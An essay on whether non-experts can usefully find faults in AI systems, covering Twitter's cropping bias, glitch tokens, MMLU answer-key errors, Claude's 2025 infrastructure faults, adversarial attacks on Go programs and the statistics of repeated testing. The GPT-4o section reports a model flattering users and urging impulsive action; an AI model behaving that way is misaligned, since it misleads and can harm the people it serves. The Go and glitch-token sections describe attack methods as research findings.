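# Can non-experts usefully criticise how AI systems reason? Amateur testing and professional evaluation compared

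## Who is a non-expert, and what makes a critique useful?

A non-expert tester of an AI system is someone who looks for its faults without training or employment in AI research or evaluation. There are many such testers because the most widely used systems, chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take questions in ordinary language, so anyone can pose a puzzle, judge the reply and post the result. Professional evaluation is testing done as paid or academic work in AI companies, government institutes, evaluation firms and universities. Whether amateurs add anything to it depends partly on how the systems work, because a chatbot's wrong answer is harder to interpret as evidence than it looks.

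### How a language model produces an answer

Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a system that developers train to predict text. The model handles text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. Its input is the prompt, which holds the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and, in most products, company instructions that the user never sees. The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Many current models write out their working at length before they answer. The same process generates that working, and the working may or may not be what led to the answer.

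The picking is usually a weighted lottery, and a setting called temperature governs how even the odds are. If token i has score s(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the favourite has a 67 per cent chance. At 0.5 its chance rises to 87 per cent, and at 2 it drops to 51. Close to zero the favourite wins almost every time, though tiny numerical differences between runs can still tip a near-tie.

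The same question in two fresh conversations may get a right answer and a wrong one, because one different token early on can change the rest of an answer. A screenshot of a mistake therefore records only one of the answers the model could have given. The tester also mostly does not know the conditions that produced it, since someone using an ordinary chat product generally cannot see the temperature or the hidden instructions, and may not know when the company has replaced the model.

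### Five kinds of tester

The word "amateur" covers people with little in common. An ordinary user comes across a fault while doing something else. An expert in another field, such as a physician or a tax lawyer, can test a system on a subject she knows better than its developers do. Hobbyists and independent researchers go looking for faults, usually unpaid, and some keep large private collections of questions. Crowdworkers are paid by the task through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Professional evaluators, by contrast, test systems for a living or as academic research.

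Crowdworkers are easily confused with users, because studies recruit both from the general public. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, distinguish them by who decides what to test. Crowdworkers complete subtasks that somebody else designed, often without a clear view of the overall goal, while users choose what to investigate and can change direction when they notice something odd. Researchers can therefore learn much from studies of crowdworkers about how people carry out instructions, but little about what those people would have thought to look for.

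People also move between these groups, sometimes within a single discovery. Shen and colleagues recount how Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, began her study of online advertising after a casual Google search linked her name with an arrest record. Joy Buolamwini's audit of facial recognition started when the software she needed for an engineering project would not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. Both women first noticed the fault as users, then proved it as specialists, so their cases are weak evidence for what non-experts can do.

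### Expertise is relative to the task

The most useful tool for deciding who is competent to criticise what is a distinction between levels of expertise from the sociology of science. Collins and Evans (2002) drew it in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, starting from their own fieldwork among scientists. Sociologists arrive with no expertise in the science. With effort they gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the practitioners and analyse what they do. Few reach contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to the science itself.

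Expertise does not require formal qualifications. Collins and Evans's main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the fells. The farmers knew how hill sheep behave and where rainwater goes, and they had worked for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans class them as contributory experts who knew more than the government's scientists in some respects. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice and did not try hard to learn their language, though it would have been enough for either side to learn the other's.

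Under the same scheme, not everybody is an expert. Collins and Evans drop the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms, because the expertise they mean belongs to small groups with specialised experience. They count a scientist outside his own specialism as an ordinary citizen. Applied to AI, this makes a housing solicitor the expert on a chatbot's tenancy advice and a machine-learning engineer the layman. Their positions reverse when the question is why the model gave bad advice. Noticing a fault and explaining it require different knowledge, so a tester can be good at one and bad at the other.

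Critics told Collins and Evans that people can tell who the experts were only after a dispute is over. They answered that decisions cannot wait that long, so someone has to identify the experts beforehand. They also admitted that they had very little to say about which fields of experience should count. These difficulties seem milder for testing AI systems than they were in the dispute over radioactive sheep. Anyone can check a claim that a model fails on some question by asking the question again, whoever made the claim. The tester's standing matters more for explanations, which are harder to check, and for whether anyone bothers to check the claim.

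Outsiders sometimes acquire that standing. Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) traces how AIDS activists in the United States won a say in the clinical trials of AIDS drugs. Mark Harrington, one of their leaders, wrote film scripts and had studied German art and film. One night he listed every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow activists. A virologist who heard his first talk to researchers said he would have punished a medical student for its inaccuracies, but later called Harrington an important contributor.

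The activists criticised the trials' methods. To keep their data clean, researchers excluded patients who had taken certain other drugs. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not enter a trial of one drug because he had already taken another. The activists pointed out that patients in this position lied to get into trials, or secretly took other medicines once they were in, so the rules meant to keep the data clean were helping to spoil it. People who knew patients' lives were well placed to see this. The Yale physician Alvan Feinstein had already distinguished "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones that accept the mess of ordinary practice, and the activists joined the pragmatic side of this existing argument. They won wider entry criteria, more varied groups of subjects, permission for patients to take other medication, and voting seats on committees of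 the National Institutes of Health.

This case does not show what happens to outsiders in general. The leading activists were mostly well-educated, middle-class white men who could bring more than a thousand protesters to an agency, and researchers needed their cooperation to fill the trials. AI developers do not depend on any one group of testers in that way. The activists' learning also had drawbacks. Epstein reports that some key activists drifted back towards the stricter trials they had once attacked, and that a divide opened between them and the rank and file. A hobbyist who studies language models for several years may likewise become an expert without formal credentials.

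### Everyday algorithm auditing and the Twitter case

Most people who find faults in AI systems have no such training. Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for what these people do, which is to detect, make sense of or probe a system's harmful behaviour while using it. "Auditing" here means testing whether a system does social harm, for instance by treating people unequally by race or gender, so the term does not cover reasoning errors in general. The argument for everyday auditing is that users put systems into situations that developers did not foresee, and recognise harms that a development team, with its own cultural blind spots, may not know to look for.

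Their fullest example concerns Twitter, which used a neural network to crop large pictures around the part that viewers were most likely to look at. In September 2020 a user named Madland posted a picture of a video call between himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. He flipped the picture so that the two men changed sides, and the preview still showed only him. Someone else placed the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was at. Another user suspected McConnell's red tie, so a tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. Flipping the picture and swapping the ties ruled out position and tie colour as explanations. These were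 sound controls, and most were devised by people with no expertise in algorithms.

Twitter had said that it tested the service for bias before using it. *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (Twitter, 2021) acknowledged users' feedback and announced the results of a new analysis, which three of the company's researchers set out in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They measured departures from parity, where the crop favours each group equally often. Dave reported for Reuters that the difference was 4 per cent in favour of white people and 8 per cent in favour of women. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the racial gap was 7 per cent among women and 2 per cent among men. The analysis did not support a further accusation, that the program cropped pictures of women to their bodies. According to Engadget, the crop was centred away from the head in only about three of every hundred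 pictures of women.

The users were right about a racial bias that the company's first checks had not shown, but they were less reliable on its size. Their threads gave the impression that the white face would be chosen nearly every time, while the study found a modest bias that was smallest among men, the group to which McConnell and Obama belong. People tend to share the pairs with striking results. The test with swapped ties used only two photographs, so it could not establish much about photographs in general. The cause also remained uncertain, and possible explanations included image backgrounds and eye colour.

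The evidence for everyday auditing as a whole has a similar problem. Shen and colleagues assembled 15 cases from their own knowledge and from searches of news and social media, where false alarms that nobody wrote about would rarely appear. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, partly avoided this problem by recruiting participants first. Their 23 everyday users searched Google Images while thinking aloud, kept a diary for two weeks, and then discussed some of the findings in groups. The diaries yielded 160 reports, about seven per person, although participants were paid for no more than six each. These were suspected harms, so the figure shows how readily people find things to report, not how often they are right. Participants' own experience of prejudice strongly guided where they looked, which helps them find faults that affect their lives but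 presumably does little to help them find others.

### Five tests of a useful critique

A critique can be useful in some ways but not others, so it helps to ask five separate questions about it: Is the failure real? Can others repeat it? Is it new? Is the explanation correct? Does the failure matter?

A failure is real if the system did what the critic claims and what it did was wrong. This can be hard to prove. From about 2011, small business owners came to believe that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. Shen and colleagues report that this led to almost 700 lawsuits. The suits failed for lack of scientific evidence, and nobody has proved the bias. With a chatbot, the tester must also know the right answer and have asked a question that has only one right answer.

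Repeatability means that other people can reproduce the failure and say roughly how often it occurs. The Twitter program had no temperature setting, so a tester could post a picture once and then try variations. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester needs to ask it many times. The Go player who beat a superhuman program in 2023 won repeatedly, which showed much more than a single win would have. Novelty is the hardest criterion for outsiders to judge, because it depends on research they may not follow and on companies' internal findings, which they cannot read.

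In the cases above, I think explanations go wrong most often, because a real failure makes any theory offered with it seem more credible.

A single error does not show what a system can do in general. A user who saw an earlier chatbot miscount the letters in a word might conclude that it could not count, but part of the problem was that it received the word as tokens rather than letters. In 2019 a Twitter user complained that the site's cropping program had cut off the heads of both women, and of neither man, in a picture of four AI researchers. The crop was bad, but it would have been wrong to infer a general bias against women from it, because Twitter's study found that the program favoured women overall.

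How much a failure matters depends on whom it harms or how much else it reveals about the system, and publicity is a poor guide to either. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel still received 2.5 out of 10 when they gave it the lowest mark on every item. Some suspected that the site was deliberately favouring mediocre hotels, and others thought it was an error. The fault was real either way, and any dissatisfied guest could reproduce it. It drew a small fraction of the attention that Yelp did, and Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

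## What have outsiders found that developers' tests missed?

In five well-documented cases from 2022 to 2025, people outside AI companies found real faults that the companies' pre-release tests had missed. But most of the discoverers whose names are known had some training in AI. When ordinary users noticed a fault first, they could say little about its cause.

### Glitch tokens

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes short strings of text that OpenAI's models could not repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins found the fault by accident while at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so they were trainees rather than amateurs.

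A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 use into clusters of similar embeddings, then looked up the token nearest the middle of each cluster. They kept getting the same few strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had nothing to do with the clusters. They correctly guessed that many of these tokens sat close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, after first wrongly guessing that the tokens had the smallest embeddings.

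A web search turned up little about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for "TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". ChatGPT had no temperature setting and kept changing, so they switched to a version of GPT-3 that they could run at temperature zero. They tried twelve slightly different wordings of the request, and GPT-3 evaded the question, spelled out unrelated words or insulted them.

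They then searched for every token with the problem. They asked the GPT-3 model to repeat all 50,257 tokens, set aside those it repeated correctly, and gave ChatGPT the remaining few thousand in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374. When they checked these failures, they found that in about 241 ChatGPT had merely completed a fragment, for example by turning "bsite" into "website", and that only about 133 were truly strange.

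Rumbelow and Watkins called the failure previously undocumented. Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal it, because testers write questions in normal language and the strange tokens looked like usernames and scraps of code from shopping sites and online games. Their partial explanation was that OpenAI had built the list of tokens from raw web text but trained its models on more carefully chosen text, in which some of the tokens hardly appeared. They said they could not explain why such tokens lay near the average.

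A year later two researchers at the AI company Cohere tested that explanation across many models. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, cited Rumbelow and Watkins and set out to find under-trained tokens automatically. Their method depends on what training does to an embedding. In many models the embedding through which the model reads a token changes noticeably only when that token appears in the training text. If it never appears, the embedding stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so a small embedding is a warning sign. Other models use the same embeddings for reading and writing. For these, Land and Bartolo took the average embedding u of some tokens that they knew to be unused, and measured how far each token's embedding e(i) pointed away from it:

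C(i) = 1 − (e(i) · u) / (‖e(i)‖ ‖u‖).

A value near zero means that the token resembles the unused ones. The researchers prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2 per cent of its tokens. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent where a normal token would get a high probability.

Typically, 0.1 to 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary failed. The pattern across models supports the explanation that tokens fail when they are rare in the training text. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's token list but was trained on different text, had 200 confirmed bad tokens, while GPT-NeoX, whose token list was built from its own training data, had 10. Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in OLMo's training text, and these counts correlated closely with the indicators they used to flag bad tokens.

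The discovery therefore passes the first four tests, because it was real, repeatable and new, and its explanation was largely right. Its importance is less clear. Few people type such strings, and by 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. Land and Bartolo argue that under-trained tokens waste space in a model's vocabulary, can break software built on the model, and may help people get round its safeguards. The fault reveals little about reasoning, because it comes from how the model takes in text.

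### Errors in the MMLU answer key

Outsiders have also found faults in the tests themselves. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for several years AI companies quoted it whenever they released a model. In 2023 the presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained, known as Philip, and the machine-learning engineer Joshua Stapleton tried to raise GPT-4's score by letting it write out its working. This meant they had to grade the answers by hand.

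One business ethics question made no sense because its options were combinations of numbered statements that were missing. Philip traced the question to its source and found that whoever copied it had left the statements out. Thirteen of the 100 business ethics questions lacked necessary context, and the pair counted at least 80 errors across the benchmark. Grading by hand mattered because a program that only compares the model's letter with the answer key would have marked a confused reply wrong without revealing the fault in the question.

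Professionals already assumed the benchmark had some errors. *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the video. A commenter called Dan H replied that almost all datasets have wrong labels, and guessed that 1 to 2 per cent of MMLU's were wrong. Another commenter supposed that researchers at the big companies knew about the errors and were correcting them.

The true rate was much higher than that guess. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject for unclear wording, for anything other than exactly one right option, and for errors in the answer key. More than 9 per cent of the sample was faulty. Weighted by subject size, the estimate for the full benchmark was 6.49 per cent. In virology 57 per cent of the questions were faulty, and in roughly a third the key gave the wrong answer.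 The formal logic key listed one formula as correct and another as wrong, although they differed only by a pair of brackets that did not affect the meaning.

These figures are also somewhat uncertain. When three annotators checked the same virology questions, their agreement scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In formal logic, they agreed completely on which questions were faulty.

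Gema and colleagues acknowledge that AI Explained had recently highlighted several faulty questions, and describe their own study as more systematic. They also cite a 2023 blog post by Daniel Erenrich on the same subject, so Philip and Stapleton's finding was only partly new. Anyone with the source text could repeat it. The pair were right that copying mistakes explained the errors in the questions they traced. Gema and colleagues found many more such mistakes, but could not establish why some of the other answers were wrong.

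The errors mattered because models had little room left to improve. OpenAI had reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, which left 13.6 points to gain, and faulty questions could account for nearly half of those. The errors could also change which model scored higher. GPT-4 beat the largest Llama 3.1 model by 0.60 to 0.57 on the full set of virology questions, but lost by 0.86 to 0.93 on the sound ones. In law and formal logic, some models scored as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model should not match wrong answers in the key that reliably by reasoning, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the key.

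Philip needed patience more than expertise to see that a question had lost half its text. Many of the virology errors would have been harder for him to spot, because a wrong answer to a properly written question looks normal to someone who does not know the subject.

### Complaints about Claude in August 2025

Ordinary users noticed that Claude's answers had got worse in the summer of 2025, and from early August a number of them complained. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent, and in late August Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

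| Fault | Models | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers meant for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the step that picks tokens | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to 12 September | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out |

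The routing error started small, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made it much more common. While the fault lasted, about 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many poor answers in a row while others saw nothing wrong.

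Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks throughout, but they did not reveal the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still end up correct, and partly because the evaluations were noisy. If a model gets 80 per cent of 1,000 questions right, chance alone typically shifts the score by about 1.3 points. Sending 0.8 per cent of the questions to the wrong server would lower the score by only about 0.6 points, even if all of those answers were wrong.

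Where the tests ran also mattered. A test on a correctly configured server cannot reveal that some customers are reaching a different one, so Anthropic has since promised to evaluate continuously on the systems that serve customers. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

The compiler bug shows that such faults can be hard to diagnose even for the developer. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. The following August, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that it had been hiding. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the bug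 on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change on that model as a precaution. It acted on Opus 3 after noticing user reports that were consistent with the bug.

Users correctly reported a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed, and it mattered to people who relied on Claude for work. But most users could not have reproduced the failure on demand, and the explanation some favoured was probably wrong. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and widely read blogger, noted on 9 September that Anthropic was answering accusations directly on its status page. In its postmortem, Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Nobody outside the company can check that denial or the percentages in the table, though the technical detail makes the account more believable.

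### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A few months earlier, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI had finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users soon noticed excessive flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

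By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's tests of the update gave conflicting results. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it.

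OpenAI trusted the favourable measurements over the experts' unease. Willison, commenting on the report in May, considered this the biggest mistake of the episode. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and said that it would in future block a release on the basis of such impressions, even when the measurements looked good.

Users also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this probably made the model more likely to flatter. It called this an early assessment and suspected that several changes had combined. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who spoke up.

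In this case, non-experts gave flattering answers a thumbs-up but also complained about the flattery. Only the complaints were critiques, because a thumbs-up records whether someone liked one answer, while someone who complains of flattery has compared many answers with what a good adviser would say.

The complaints clearly described a real and important problem, since OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and linked it to risks for users' mental health. OpenAI does not say how easily users could reproduce it. OpenAI already knew about this kind of fault, but users named what its testers had only sensed. Users could not explain the behaviour because they did not know what the company had changed in training. It is also hard to tell how much their complaints contributed, because OpenAI was watching its own usage data that weekend and does not separate the two.

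### An amateur at Go

Kellin Pelrine's victories over superhuman Go programs are weaker evidence for amateur testing than they first appear. He was an amateur at Go, ranked one level below the top amateur level according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. But he was also a member of the AI research team that found the programs' weakness, and an algorithm found it before he did.

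*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go programs like KataGo normally improve by playing against copies of themselves. This one played against a fixed version of KataGo, then moved on to a stronger version once it could win reliably. It therefore learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play well.

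The attacking program's first trick was to take one corner of the board, scatter a few stones in KataGo's territory and then pass. KataGo, apparently far ahead, also passed, which ended the game. Human players would have awarded KataGo the win, but under the computer scoring rules the team used, the scattered stones stopped its territory from counting, so it lost. Some Go players objected that the trick didn't expose a real weakness, because it worked only under those rules.

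The researchers blocked the trick and trained their attacking program further, and it found a second trick that also works under human rules. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker places a small group and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly rates such rings as almost impossible to capture and does not respond until too late. The attacker won 96 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and 72 per cent against a much stronger setting.

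Pelrine learned the method by studying the program's games, then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, reports that he beat JBXKata005, then the strongest program on a popular Go server, in 14 of 15 games. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) also reports that he beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at settings that top professionals cannot normally beat.

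In a further experiment, Tony Wang, a team member and a novice at Go, played the attacking program himself and won comfortably. The program had therefore beaten KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by being a stronger player.

Earlier testing had missed the weakness because it consisted mostly of ordinary games. Gleave and colleagues say that such rings rarely occur when people play each other. They also suggest that if humans could have won with the passing trick, someone would probably have noticed it years earlier. Even large numbers of users can miss a weakness that normal play rarely exposes. Thousands of people had played Go programs, but they played to win by normal means, and hardly anyone had reason to build such an odd position.

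After the team published the method, amateurs spread it, and other Go enthusiasts used it to beat the programs Sai and Fine Art. The weakness has also been hard to remove. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, yet *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a newly trained attacker that won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply before each move.

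The finding does well on all five tests. It is among the strongest evidence that a system can outplay every human and still fail in a way a human can exploit. About non-experts, it shows only that they can use a flaw once someone has explained it to them.

### The missing false alarms

People know about these five cases because they were successes. Failed reports drop out of the record, and this survivorship bias makes outsiders' criticism look more reliable than it was. Readers can't tell from these cases whether the five confirmed faults came from ten reports or ten million.

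Judging outsiders fairly requires knowing what share of their reports are right and what share of the real faults they find. Land and Bartolo could calculate both figures for their own method because they checked every token in OLMo that they could test. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 were bad. Their shortlist of 993 suspects included 175 of these, so it caught 92 per cent of the bad tokens, but only 18 per cent of the suspects were bad. None of the five cases provides such figures for members of the public. The MMLU video has the same gap on a smaller scale, since a list of errors that someone happened to notice gives only a minimum count, and a random sample was needed to estimate the error rate.

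The Claude episode suggests that the record leaves out false alarms. In early August only one of the three faults was active, and it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, so most of the disappointing answers people noticed then presumably had other causes. Anthropic does not say how many complaints it receives in a normal month, or how often a rise in complaints turns out not to reflect a fault. Companies have little reason to publish a report when they investigate and find no fault.

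If a user reports a real flaw and nobody checks the report, the flaw is never counted as an outsider's discovery. Most faults that developers catch before release also stay private, so a list of what their tests missed cannot show whether outsiders find more than professionals do.

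## How can a tester rule out chance?

Someone who has seen a chatbot fail once knows that it can fail, but not how often. She can estimate the rate by repeating the question and doing some arithmetic, which requires no access to the model's inner workings. The arithmetic can only help rule out chance, so a failure that chance is unlikely to explain may still come from an oddity in the question.

### What a screenshot leaves out

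Suppose a model fails a question 2 per cent of the time and 500 people each ask it once. About ten of them will see a failure. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^500 = 0.99996,

so somebody will almost certainly have a screenshot to post. But the same would be true if the model failed half the time. A reader who sees only the screenshot can't tell a 2 per cent failure rate from a 50 per cent one.

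A screenshot of a chatbot's failure is weak evidence that the failure is common when hundreds of people asked the question and only those who saw a failure had anything to post. Popular chatbots have many more users, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries is almost certain to turn up by the time 100,000 people have asked. One person who picks a question in advance, asks it once and gets a failure has better evidence, because that result is 25 times as likely at a failure rate of 50 per cent as at 2 per cent.

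A screenshot of one brilliant answer can't rule out chance either. In *Seriously Testing LLMs*, Bach (2025) complains that enthusiasts demonstrate their favourite prompts once, "not 10 times, nor 50 times". A single genuine failure can still matter a great deal if the system should never make that mistake, such as recommending a lethal dose of a medicine.

### How many tries are enough?

The remedy is to ask the question again, in a fresh conversation each time, and count every answer. Suppose the model gets it wrong 20 times out of 20. Its true success rate might be zero, but a model that succeeds with probability p would also fail 20 times running with probability (1 − p)^20. By the usual convention, a tester rules out any value of p that would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time. For n tries, the largest value that survives is

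p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 20 tries this gives 0.139, so the model might still get the question right about 14 per cent of the time. The rule of three, a shortcut that needs no calculator, divides 3 by the number of tries and gives 15 per cent.

| Tries, all wrong | Highest plausible success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

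The table also applies when a model gets every answer right. Twenty correct answers do not rule out a failure rate of 14 per cent. If a model fails 2 per cent of the time, a tester must ask 149 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Most results are mixed, and for those the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a share s of n tries succeeded, the interval runs between the two values of

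[s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against a top Go program make a useful example. His success rate was 93 per cent, and the Wilson interval runs from 70 to 99 per cent. He was clearly much better than even, but 15 games cannot show whether he would lose one game in four or one in fifty.

The formula most textbooks teach first, s ± z √(s(1 − s)/n), would put his true rate between 81 and 106 per cent. For the model that failed 20 times out of 20, it gives zero with no margin of error, where Wilson gives 0 to 16 per cent. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on efficient evaluation, includes a checklist that warns against error bars that extend to impossible values, and it uses Wilson intervals for its own results. The full title of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the approximation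 behind the simpler formula "with fewer than a few hundred datapoints", which covers nearly all amateur testing. With very few items, no formula helps much. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers software for small evaluations that prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Trying many questions

A hobbyist with a large private collection of questions can create the screenshot problem on her own. Suppose a model answers each of her 100 questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and she asks each one five times. The model has only a 0.9 per cent chance of getting any given question wrong three or more times, but a 58 per cent chance of doing so on at least one of the 100. If she publishes only that question's results, readers will think the model usually gets it wrong.

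The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of questions tried. With 100 questions, the threshold becomes 0.05 per cent. Three failures out of five then no longer count as evidence that a question is unusually hard. Four failures still count, but only narrowly, because a question with a 10 per cent failure rate would produce four or more failures in five tries 0.046 per cent of the time.

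The tester has to count the questions she tried and dropped, as well as any rewordings. Rewordings are easy to forget because a small change of wording doesn't feel like a new test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Willison (2023) on a disputed study of ChatGPT's politics, observed that chatbots are so sensitive to the prompt that people can find evidence for whatever they want to believe.

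Bonferroni's correction can also be too strict. Arawjo criticises its routine use where comparisons share the same items and so tend to produce errors together. The hobbyist can avoid this problem by running a fresh test. She picks her most suspicious question, discards the five answers that made it look suspicious, and asks it 20 more times. If its true failure rate is 10 per cent, she should see about two failures, and the question would no longer look suspicious. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, applied the same principle when they checked entries on models held back from the contestants.

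### Many answers to few questions

Asking a model the same question 200 times gives a precise estimate of how often it fails that question, but almost no evidence about how it handles similar ones. To show that the model is bad at physics puzzles in general, for example, a tester needs to try a sample of different puzzles.

Statisticians call answers to the same question a cluster, because they tend to be right or wrong together. If there are m answers per question, the cost of clustering is the design effect,

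1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between questions. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. If ρ is 0, repeating a question is as good as asking a new one. If ρ is 1, the model always gives the same result on the same question, and repeats add nothing.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from almost zero to almost certain. ρ is then one third. If a tester asks 10 such questions 20 times each, the design effect is 7.3, so her 200 answers are as informative as about 27 independent ones. Her estimate of the model's average score has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, compared with 7 if she had asked 200 different questions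 once each. Some repetition is still worthwhile when new questions are hard to write. In Miller's example, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times halves it, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

Clustering also affects professional benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that accounting for this tripled the standard error of one model's score. By my arithmetic, the 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The smaller test in the forum post *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* collected 320 answers, from four models that each answered five times per topic in each of two runs. These answers covered only eight topics, so the sample size for any claim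 about topics in general is eight.

Some testers set the temperature to zero to stop the answers varying. Miller advises against this. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60 per cent of the time at the normal setting will get it right every time at zero, and one that gets it right 40 per cent of the time will always get it wrong. This reduces the variation in answers to each question but increases the differences between questions, and in one of Miller's examples that part of the variance triples. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) report in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* that some models' answers still vary at zero, even with a fixed random seed.

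An interval therefore means little until the tester has said what it estimates. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a review of work on using language models to screen scientific abstracts, points out that researchers who have already classified every abstract have the whole population, so they have no sampling error to report unless they mean to generalise beyond those abstracts.

### The winter break claim

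In late 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving shorter answers or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November, CIO Dive reported. Some users speculated that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December, and might be doing the same because its hidden instructions include the date.

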